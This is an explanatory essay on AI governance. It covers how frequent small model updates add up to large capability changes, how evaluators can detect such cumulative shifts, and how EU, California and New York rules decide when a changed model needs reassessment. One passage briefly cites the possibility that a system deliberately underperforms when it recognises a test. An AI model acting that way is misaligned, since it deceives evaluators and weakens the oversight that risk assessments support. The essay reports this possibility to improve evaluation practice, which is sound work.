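# Staged deployment and incremental capability change in AI governance

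## How AI models change between releases

Staged deployment means opening access to an AI model in steps, first to the developer's staff, then to selected outside users, then to everyone. Incremental capability change is growth in a model's abilities through many small updates instead of one large release. The laws, company rules and outside checks that make up AI governance have to account for both at once. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind update their models so often that a model's abilities can change greatly even if no single release looks large.

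*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, describes an imagined healthcare start-up that builds an assistant for people with mental-health problems. The start-up can't afford to train a large model, so it rents access to a supplier's model, writes instructions for it and tests the result before launch. The supplier updates the model every few weeks. After one seemingly routine update, the assistant starts to give dubious health advice and tell patients what they want to hear, and the start-up withdraws it. The start-up had changed nothing, but its tests covered a version of the model that patients no longer used. The case closely resembles what happened in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users and the company reversed it.

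### Models, versions and updates

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which the developer sets by training. Pre-training comes first and is usually the largest run. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code, and the training software adjusts the numbers after each error. In post-training, which covers all later training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, rewards answers that people prefer, and trains it on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming.

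Evidence from the last two years suggests that an update involving only post-training isn't necessarily minor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 6 points a year among ordinary models and by 14 points a year among "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In an earlier analysis, it noted that the faster growth roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and with developers' heavier use of reinforcement learning, a post-training method that rewards success at tasks. The timing doesn't establish the cause, but it makes it hard to justify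 approving an update with little scrutiny just because the developer left pre-training alone.

A model version is one fixed state of a model that a developer uses or offers, whether or not it has a new name. An update is any change to a model, or to the tools, instructions and safeguards around it, after people first use it. Better tools or more computing time for each answer can improve a system's performance without changing the model itself. A capability evaluation tests what a version can do, and its results strictly apply only to the version tested.

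A model's name often does not identify which version is in use. Businesses usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the supplier's computers. Many suppliers give each version a dated label, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Customers who request a dated label keep that version until the supplier retires it, while those who request the general name get whichever version the supplier currently assigns to it. People who use a chat app mostly cannot choose which version they get.

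How much can change under one name? Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 allow a rough answer, because they score some dated versions separately.

| Name that stayed the same | Earlier version's score | Later version's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 (March 2023) | 121.9 (June 2023) |
| GPT-4o | 128.8 (May 2024) | 129.4 (November 2024) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 (June 2024) | 134.3 (October 2024) |
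| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 (December 2024) | 137.1 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 (March 2025) | 145.8 (June 2025) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 (April 2026) | 155.2 (August 2026) |

Some of these differences may be noise. GPT-4 seems to have got worse in June 2023, but the two versions' 90% uncertainty intervals overlap. The intervals for V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, do not overlap, and its rise of six points in under four months matches about five months of progress at the frontier. Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched under different names more than eight months apart, at about eight points. DeepSeek also updated its V4 Flash model in July 2026. According to a release tracker maintained by the company Evertune, DeepSeek retrained Flash for coding and tool use and left the price unchanged for existing API customers, and the retrained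 model beat the larger V4 Pro on such tasks. The tracker is a weak source, but Epoch also scores the retrained Flash higher, at 154.4 against 149.2 for the April version of V4 Pro.

### What developers' changelogs contained

The Future Society analysed 143 changelogs (developers' public lists of changes to their products) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. In 2024, the leading companies released only a handful of new foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many products) and updated those models hundreds of times. The data predate the models of 2026, but few other counts show what the updates consisted of.

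The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and mapped each type to the sources of "systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation as systemic risks. The researchers also had in mind the more mundane matter of how many people and services depend on a model and how far a fault in it would spread.

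The article mentions several kinds of change. Anthropic let Claude 3.5 Sonnet write longer outputs, Mistral added web search to its assistant, Le Chat, and DeepMind released the Gemini app for iPhones. Other entries concerned small performance gains, tools for software developers, or better safeguards.

On this classification, 61.1% of the updates could raise systemic risk, through new features, greater capability or wider deployment, and 4.8% concentrated on safety and security. The 61.1% is a judgement about potential risk, not observed harm. The method also raises this figure by treating wider deployment as a source of risk, so a phone app counts, as will most of what a company does to make its product more useful. Neither percentage matches a whole number of updates out of 143, so both are probably based on some other count, perhaps of the separate changes listed within each changelog.

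The 4.8% figure measures how often safety was the main point of a published entry, not how much of the developers' effort went into safety. A developer can improve a model's safeguards as part of a larger update, or prefer not to advertise a new defence to the people it is meant to stop. Still, the figure suggests that someone who followed the changelogs to learn how a model's risks were changing would have read a great deal about features and very little about safeguards.

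The most useful finding on small steps is probably that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than their own initial releases. It is unclear from the article whether these are relative gains or percentage points. A model that initially solved half the mathematics problems would end at about 66% if the gain is relative and 82% if it is in percentage points. Someone who compared each update only with the previous one could have seen a series of modest improvements and missed the total.

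### How often new models arrive

The pace has picked up since. In July 2026, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI calculated how long each record-setting model had stayed at the top of the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead the index from then through June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

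Lee counted any rise in the score, however small, as a change of leader, and some of the differences fall within the margin of error. Epoch also recalculates all scores as it adds benchmarks and models, which can change who leads. In Lee's edition of the data, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead at the end of June, but in the September edition Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken it on 9 June by less than a point. The September table still shows 17 leaders since GPT-4, with a median of 49 days between one and the next. By 1 September Claude Fable 5 had led for 84 days, which is long by recent standards, so turnover at the top may have slowed over the summer.

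This was not true of models below the top. The same table contains 58 models released between 1 January and 13 August 2026, nearly two a week. That is a minimum, because Epoch AI scores only models with results from at least four benchmarks and concentrates on those that might be at the frontier.

Changes in which model leads mostly reflect competition between companies. A business that buys from a single supplier sees changes less often, but not by much. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and versions 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 followed by late July 2026, at intervals of six to ten weeks. A start-up that needs two months to test a medical product would always have been one version behind.

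Gains from one leading model to the next have also become smaller, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* pointed out. In autumn 2024, the first reasoning models each beat the previous best by at least six points. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the lead changed seven times, by no more than 3.2 points each time. Those seven gains total 12.5 points, well over the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

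The International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of the evidence that informs governments and is backed by 30 countries, has run into the same problem. Its leaders decided in 2025 that one edition a year was too slow. Significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks, according to their summary of the first interim update, listed by the research institute Mila. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they wrote that capabilities that would have startled people a year earlier were "now footnotes in product updates".

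### Rules written for releases

Most company and government rules on dangerous capabilities are tied to the release of a model. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities require which tests and safeguards. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers to write one and follow it. Frameworks use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the developer must take additional measures. For example, a framework might say that once a model can give an untrained person real help towards a biological weapon, the developer must protect the model against theft and block requests for such help before offering the model to anyone. In staged deployment, the developer makes a model available in steps, from internal use to selected users to general release, and at each step can review what happened and decide whether to continue.

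It isn't obvious whether frequent small updates make these tools work better or worse. There is a good case for small steps. If a model's ability grows by eight points over four updates, users and testers encounter each new ability while it is still limited, faults are found when less is at stake, and the developer can easily return to the previous version. Updates also fix problems. A developer that could change its models only once a year would leave known weaknesses open for months, and its one large update would be harder to test than any of the small ones.

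The small size of each update is also an argument against incremental release. A modest update gives people little reason to repeat expensive tests, and a comparison with last month's version will nearly always be reassuring. Meanwhile, customers build products on each version and workers adapt to it, so it becomes harder to return to much earlier versions.

Which of the two cases is stronger depends first on whether anyone can see the shift. On Epoch's index, the uncertainty intervals of Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 each overlap with the next one's, so a cautious reader could have called every step a tie. But the intervals of the first and last, less than six months apart, do not overlap. It also depends on whether developers and regulators can govern the shift in stages if they can see it, with fresh assessments at the right moments, limits on access, and a way to go back when something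 goes wrong. Finally, it depends on whether a long run of steps, each acceptable to the people who approved it, could lead, before anyone notices, to a state that nobody chose and nobody can reverse.

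## Measuring a shift that is spread over many releases

On any noisy test, the scores of successive versions overlap, as those of the Claude Opus versions do, when the gain from one version to the next is smaller than the error in the scores. To measure the total gain, evaluators usually pick one earlier version as a fixed baseline and compare every later version with it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests every version on 200 tasks. The first version solves 50% of them, and each release raises the true success rate by 3 percentage points. The measured rate can differ from the true rate because of luck in which tasks the evaluator picked and how each attempt went. The standard error, the typical size of this chance error, is about 3.5 points for one version and about 5 points for the difference between two.

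Evaluators usually call a measured difference real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Here the difference would have to be nearly 10 points. A true gain of 3 points would produce a measured difference that large only about 9% of the time. To detect that gain 80% of the time, a common target, the developer would need about 4,400 tasks per version.

Comparing each release with the first version detects the shift much better, because the gain accumulates across releases but the error does not. After eight releases the success rate is 74%, which is 24 points above the fixed baseline. That gain is about five standard errors, and chance almost never produces one that large.

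| Release | True success rate | Chance of detecting a change from the previous version | Chance of detecting a change from the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 56% | 9% | 23% |
| 4 | 62% | 9% | 68% |
| 6 | 68% | 10% | 96% |
| 8 | 74% | 10% | over 99% |

The weak result at each step is easy to misread as evidence that nothing changed. If the first update shows a gain of 3 points, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 13. A developer who claims that an update is minor should have to show that the data rule out a large gain, and 200 tasks are too few to show that.

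Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that when an argument leads from a test score to a decision about real use, good evidence for each step is not automatically good evidence for the whole argument. A series of version comparisons can fail in the same way. "Version 2 is about as capable as version 1" may be a fair summary of the data, and so may each later comparison. It doesn't follow that version 9 is about as capable as version 1, because each "about" allows a difference of several points, and those differences can add up.

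Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Even if the model never changes, each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference, and eight independent comparisons have a 34% chance of showing at least one (1 − 0.95⁸). The true figure for consecutive versions is slightly lower, because neighbouring comparisons share a version. A steady rise of 3 points per release would set off at least one alarm about half the time, so a single alarm in eight releases is poor evidence of whether the model has changed. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by eight, which raises the gap needed for an alarm to nearly 14 points. The chance of detecting a single 3-point step then falls below 2%, but comparing the eighth release with the first would still detect the rise about 99% of the time.

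### What paired tasks improve

The figure of 4,400 applies when the evaluator draws a separate set of tasks for each version. It is better to give both versions the same tasks and look only at those where the results differ, because a task that both solve or both fail gives no information about which is better. Suppose the results differ on 10% of tasks, with 6.5% solved only by the new version and 3.5% only by the old one. The net gain is again 3 points, but its standard error falls from 5 points to about 2.2. The chance of detecting the gain rises from 9% to about 27%, and about 860 tasks would be enough for an 80% chance.

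That is a large reduction, though 860 tasks is still more than four times as many as in the original test. Pairing also helps less when the versions disagree often, and luck on individual attempts creates disagreement, so evaluators repeat their runs. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, runs each model around eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Repetition averages out the luck, but it doesn't correct for a set of tasks that represents the real work badly.

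Comparing each release with the previous version is still useful for tracing a fault to the update that caused it, but it can't measure the total shift across many releases.

### Keeping the baseline usable

A fixed baseline requires an old version that still runs and a test that stays the same, and both are hard to keep. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. To compute it, METR times people on each task, fits a curve relating a model's success rate to those times, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged METR's set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on the new set, partly because some older models were no longer available. The estimates changed mainly because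 of the new tasks and random noise.

A developer has an advantage over METR here because it can keep old versions of its models after it stops selling them. When it replaces part of a test, it can run the old and new tasks on the same versions to separate a change in the model from a change in the test. The obvious baseline is the version that last had a full risk assessment, whether the next assessment is triggered by elapsed time or added compute.

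An average score can also stay the same while behaviour changes. If an update fixes 10 tasks out of 200 and breaks 10 others, the score does not move. Reynolds uses a constructed example with known true values to show how a stable average can hide differences between items that a later decision depends on.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic that would catch some of these changes. Each version of a system maps a request to a type of outcome: it answers, declines, passes the case to a person or authorises an action. The drift between version t and version t+1 is the probability that the two versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

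D(t, t+1) = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from normal use, and g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for it. In practice the operator estimates the probability on a stored set of requests that it reuses at every update. If the drift is above zero, somebody should inspect the requests whose outcomes changed, though the new outcomes may be better.

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic doesn't detect changes in the content of an answer. If a system used to give useless instructions for something harmful and now gives accurate ones, it counts as having answered both times, so the statistic shows no drift. They therefore recommend scoring correctness separately. Their paper is conceptual and reports no data, so it's unclear how large the drift is in real systems.

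The statistic also compares only neighbouring versions. If eight updates each change the outcome of 2% of requests, the share of requests that the latest version treats differently from the first could be anywhere from 0%, if the later changes undo the earlier ones, to 16%, if they never overlap. The consecutive figures would be 2% in both cases. Replacing t with the baseline version would measure the total shift, and it needs no new data, because the operator already has a stored set of requests and only has to save each version's outcomes.

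### How small gains become a jump

On long tasks, a 3-point gain in the success rate at each step can raise the completion rate by much more than 3 points. If a task has 30 steps and a single failure ruins it, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the 30th power. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes the task 4% of the time. At 95% it finishes 21% of the time, and at 98% it finishes 55% of the time. The 3-point gain from 95% to 98% raises the completion rate nearly twice as much as the 5-point gain from 90% to 95%.

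In real tasks, a model can notice a mistake and go back, so one error doesn't always mean failure. Steps also vary in difficulty, so a model may complete 20 and always get stuck on the next. The arithmetic still explains why a modest update can turn a task from nearly impossible to routine. Testing the whole task also takes fewer attempts. An evaluator would need several hundred attempts per version to detect the rise from 95% to 98% on single steps, but only 30 to 40 on the whole 30-step task.

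The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run a test of this kind on a simulated company network. A model must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs, and that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

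In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint (saved state) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint finished 6 of 10 runs. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step would have risen only from about 96.3% to 98.4%.

Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to distinguish the doubling of the completion rate from chance. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed around 40 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 30% to 60%. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. Even if the earlier checkpoint failed all ten runs there, the p-value would be about 0.21, which is too high to rule out chance.

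Even so, the improvement is probably real, because it also appears in other tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put the newer checkpoint about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The earlier checkpoint was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of that trend. AISI's ranges are among the benchmarks, so the two sources aren't fully independent, but most of the data come from elsewhere.

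According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave selected organisations the newer checkpoint on 7 April. AISI's first results, published that month under the same model name, came from the older, weaker one. Anyone who relied on those results to judge the model in use would have underestimated it, and no new release would have alerted them. AISI likewise concludes that later versions of one model can meaningfully change its estimate of what the best models can do.

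### A model of late detection

Test results can lag behind an AI system's abilities because of noise, or because the evaluator has no good tests at the level that matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the second problem. They place all dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity and assume that evaluators can order their tests along it. An AI system has a true level, y, that evaluators can't see. Tests above y detect nothing, because the system lacks those abilities. A test below y may or may not reveal the ability it targets. The evaluators report the highest level that any test revealed. The model excludes false positives, so the reported level can be lower than the true one but never higher.

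How far it falls short depends on test sensitivity, written r. This is the rate at which tests around a given level reveal the ability, setting aside any tests for greater dangers. It is high where evaluators have many good tests and low where they have few. The probability that the reported level is no higher than some level x is

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from x to y.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, then once the true level has passed a danger threshold by a distance d, the chance that the tests have shown the crossing is 1 − exp(−k × d). The reported level settles at about 1/k below the true level.

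Bova and colleagues work through cases on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 and one unit of progress per period. Their figures correspond to a sensitivity of 2 in the well-tested case, where evaluators detect the crossing half a period late on average. In the poorly tested case, with a quarter of that sensitivity, the average delay is 1.5 periods and the chance of missing the crossing is just under 10%. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody has paid for harder tests, that chance rises to about 40%. In the well-tested case it rises from almost zero to only about 10%, because good tests still cover the range between the threshold and level 6. If the threshold itself lies in the range that lacks good tests, evaluators miss the crossing more than 80% of the time in both cases.

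Bova and colleagues recommend that evaluators balance their spending between tests of what current systems can do and tests for the threshold. If evaluators build only tests of current abilities, their estimate falls further and further behind. With only threshold tests, they get no warning as a system approaches the threshold, and people may conclude that danger is far off.

The numbers are illustrative, and the paper acknowledges that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. It examines published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and finds it hard to infer a sensitivity from either. For small updates, the most important simplification is probably the assumption that there are no false positives. Real evaluators have to decide whether a slightly higher score reflects greater ability or chance, which brings back the 200-task problem.

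### Tests without enough hard tasks

A fixed baseline stops working when the model nears the top of the test. If one version solves 98% of the tasks, its successor can score at most 2 points higher, however much more capable it is. Many of the most important tests for dangerous capabilities are now at or near this limit.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The reason is that too few of the tasks are long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that the organisation must build much longer ones. METR does not seem to have released a newer set since. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file still used Time Horizon 1.1 on 6 October 2026,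 and its last logged update was on 8 May.

The uncertainty is already large below 16 hours. Metavert lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The central estimate more than doubled in one release, but the intervals overlap. METR also found that fitting other reasonable curve shapes lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time, by up to 100%.

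AISI has the same difficulty with its set of shorter cyber tasks, separate from the ranges. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) processed per task. AISI says that without this limit, success rates are too high to calculate time horizons.

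Scores also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the evaluator gave it too little computing power, poor tools or bad instructions. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve beyond that, especially for recent models. Better tools and more computing power when the model runs are non-model gains, so a user with more money or patience than the evaluator can get more out of the same version. Bova and colleagues also list the possibility that a system deliberately does worse when it recognises a test.

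A fair comparison over time needs the same budget and tools for every version, as AISI's limit provides, but a good estimate of what a version can do needs the best budget and tools available. Evaluators can run both kinds of test but should keep the results separate. A developer that improves its tools and gives them only to the new version cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the model. If it never improves them, its results may stay flat while customers with better tools do much more with the model.

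Saturated tests can also make two unequal models look the same. Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. That maximum may be well below 100% if some tasks contain errors. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a clear gap between the two models.

### Do small steps make the next one easier to predict?

The statistics above are an argument against judging small steps one at a time, but the same arithmetic is a strong argument for taking small steps.

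In the 200-task example, the developer has scores for nine versions, the original and its eight successors. A straight line fitted to all nine gives the gain per release with a standard error of about half a point, and predicts the next version's success rate with a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the developer had released only the first and last of these versions, its forecast for the next equally large release would have a standard error of about 8 points, even ignoring the test's ceiling. It also couldn't check whether progress followed a straight line. Many small releases make forecasts more precise because they supply more data and each forecast extends less far ahead.

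The detection model of Bova and colleagues supports the same conclusion. With a sensitivity of 2, a system that advances one full unit at a time from the threshold will be about 1.2 units past it, on average, when tests first show the crossing, compared with about 0.55 units for a system that advances a tenth of a unit at a time. Bova and colleagues warn that evaluators learn less about how danger grows with capability from a few large jumps, which can also produce surprises. Where existing systems are close to a threshold and past test results have been too low, they suggest that governments consider requiring developers to scale up in increments.

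Measured progress has been smooth enough to track across releases. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, across several generations of models. AISI estimated in February 2026 that models' time horizon on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so it doesn't depend on a single release. AISI's analysis of METR's software results gives a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Governments can use this rate to plan their next round of tests, and developers can use it to prepare safeguards before they need them.

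But the rate has changed. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 update, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first estimate implies nearly threefold growth and the second nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

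In another area, a forecast of the length of task that models can complete without first writing out their reasoning was further off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the forecasters, using data from 2019 to April 2026, expected this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is already at about 30 minutes, so years of earlier data did little to help predict the next model.

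A more basic objection is that even a perfectly smooth trend can lead to an abrupt change in what matters. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI to uranium. Adding a little more uranium can raise the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces from just below one to just above one. The individual collisions are no different, but a reaction that used to die out now runs away. The supplement's other example is the human brain, which is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and broadly similar in structure. That difference was enough for people to reach the Moon. The supplement suggests that AI systems able to build better AI systems could produce a similar threshold through feedback.

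These analogies show that smooth inputs don't always produce smooth results. They are weak evidence about whether or when AI will behave this way, and according to the supplement, nobody knows where the thresholds are. The human case is a single example, and its cause is disputed. Still, a steady trend line can't refute the argument, because if the argument is right, the line will stay steady right up to the threshold.

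The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of jump. The jump on a 30-step task looks sudden only to an evaluator who records just complete runs. An evaluator who tracks success at each step can see it coming and estimate how much more reliable the system must become to complete the task routinely. AISI's records of the average number of steps completed are useful for this reason. More small releases provide more of these measurements, so the case for small steps seems right for this kind of jump. When the cause of a jump is unknown, evaluators have no equivalent quantity to track, and smaller releases would help only by limiting how far past the threshold a system gets before somebody notices.

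Even that benefit depends on testing. In the model of Bova and colleagues, the advantage of small steps disappears if evaluators test only every tenth one, because the system then moves a full unit between tests. It also disappears if the tests have no sensitivity beyond the threshold. A developer that skips the hard tests on ten updates because each is small gives its evaluators no more warning than a developer that makes one large release. It may give them less, since a large release would have prompted a full set of tests. Limited releases can provide some of the missing evidence, but only about abilities that the first users happen to try.

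## Deciding when a change needs a fresh risk assessment

To decide whether an update needs a new risk assessment, a developer or regulator has to know whether the last one covered a single version, everything sold under one name, or everything built from one training run. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have defined this scope differently, which affects how much a model can change before anyone has to reassess its risks.

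### What the law treats as one model

The EU uses the largest unit. Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, set out in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model. Two releases a year apart that grew out of one pre-training run are legally one model, even if the second is far more capable.

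A developer could improve a model for years without ever creating a new one, but the Commission closes most of this loophole by making the duties continuous. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, whatever the model is called. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can combine ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines don't specify how large a change must be before the lighter checks stop being enough. They also aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

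A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the European Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model that carries systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one that doesn't. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently that large.

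I don't expect this rule to catch much incremental change. A small amount of targeted training can add a skill or weaken a safeguard while using far less than a third of the original computing. The rule also refers to "the modification" in the singular. A company that makes four changes, each using 10% of the original computing, would cross the threshold only if the changes were counted together.

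The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts changes cumulatively, at least at first. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a model starts at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and each update adds 3 × 10²⁴, the fourth update makes it a frontier model, even though each update adds only about 3% of the original training compute.

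Once a model crosses the threshold, the count no longer matters. The developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A company could choose to compare each version only with the previous one and never find a substantial modification. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't have to publish a framework or explain how they decide.

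The law also mainly requires disclosure. In its report, a large developer must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. If the framework doesn't call for a new assessment after an update, the law doesn't separately require one.

New York has largely copied this approach. The governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original act did not require a transparency report and that the amendment took the idea from California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, adds up computing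 in the same way and lets developers define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to describe their method "in detail". Its section on rulemaking authority might allow the state to set a common definition later.

| Rule | What counts as one model | Do small changes add up? | Who decides that a change is large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original developer | Everything built from one large pre-training run | Yes, because the duty to assess is continuous | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office if it follows the code of practice |
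| EU, other companies that modify a model | The modified model, if the change is significant | Unclear | The modifying company, with one-third of the original computing as a guide |
| California and New York | Each new or "substantially modified" version | Yes for the 10²⁶ threshold; after that it depends on the developer's method | The developer |

### Gains that leave the model unchanged

The numerical thresholds in these rules are all based on measures of training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a growing share of capability comes from non-model gains, and they describe three kinds.

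Inference gains come from using more computation each time a model answers. A user can let the model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and combine them. With one such technique, a small version of the open model Qwen3 performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini at its high setting. Google's Gemini 3 is generally a better model than DeepSeek-V3.2, but DeepSeek-V3.2 beat it on several prominent benchmarks by processing 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

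Systems gains come from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate instructions or software that coordinates several copies. Goemans and colleagues also include fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Their main example is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Outsiders can also build these systems, as a Chinese state-sponsored group did in autumn 2025 with a complex one around Anthropic's Claude Code. Such a system costs little compared with pre-training, and anyone can copy it once its design is known.

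Asset gains come from resources that the developer and its testers never had, such as classified weapons data, undisclosed software flaws or specialised hardware. The size of these gains is hard to estimate because the resources are secret, but it could be large. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computing would have.

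Apart from narrow fine-tuning, which uses a small amount of computing, none of these changes moves a model closer to a training threshold. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model under California law, no matter how much computing goes into each answer. If a company builds a powerful hacking system around someone else's model without training it further, none of the computing it uses counts toward the EU's one-third rule.

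The three kinds of gain also differ in who can see them. A developer knows when it raises its own model's reasoning budget or connects it to a web browser, and can treat either as an update that might need an assessment. But it sees only part of what its customers build and is unlikely to see what a government does with classified data. A trigger based on the developer's own actions will therefore miss many systems gains and nearly all asset gains.

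Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in rules that also cover customers and cloud providers. They acknowledge that most systems built on top of models don't advance what AI can do, and that advances in the base model may remain the main constraint. They also call for better ways to measure gains that come from outside the model, which suggests that nobody can yet say how much of recent progress came from them. I still find the main point convincing, because whatever the exact share, one well-designed system around an old model is enough to make an old assessment wrong.

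Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly test what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the absolute limit of what it can do. A reassessment could then become due even if the model hasn't changed. For example, if the price of computing falls by 90%, a criminal with the same budget can buy ten times as many attempts.

### Models that learn from their users

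An AI system that kept learning during use would be even harder to fit into these rules. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself from everyday use. His closest example was the coding company Cursor, which updates its Tab model several times a day. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues still described language models as largely static, partly because a model that learns new tasks tends to get worse at old ones.

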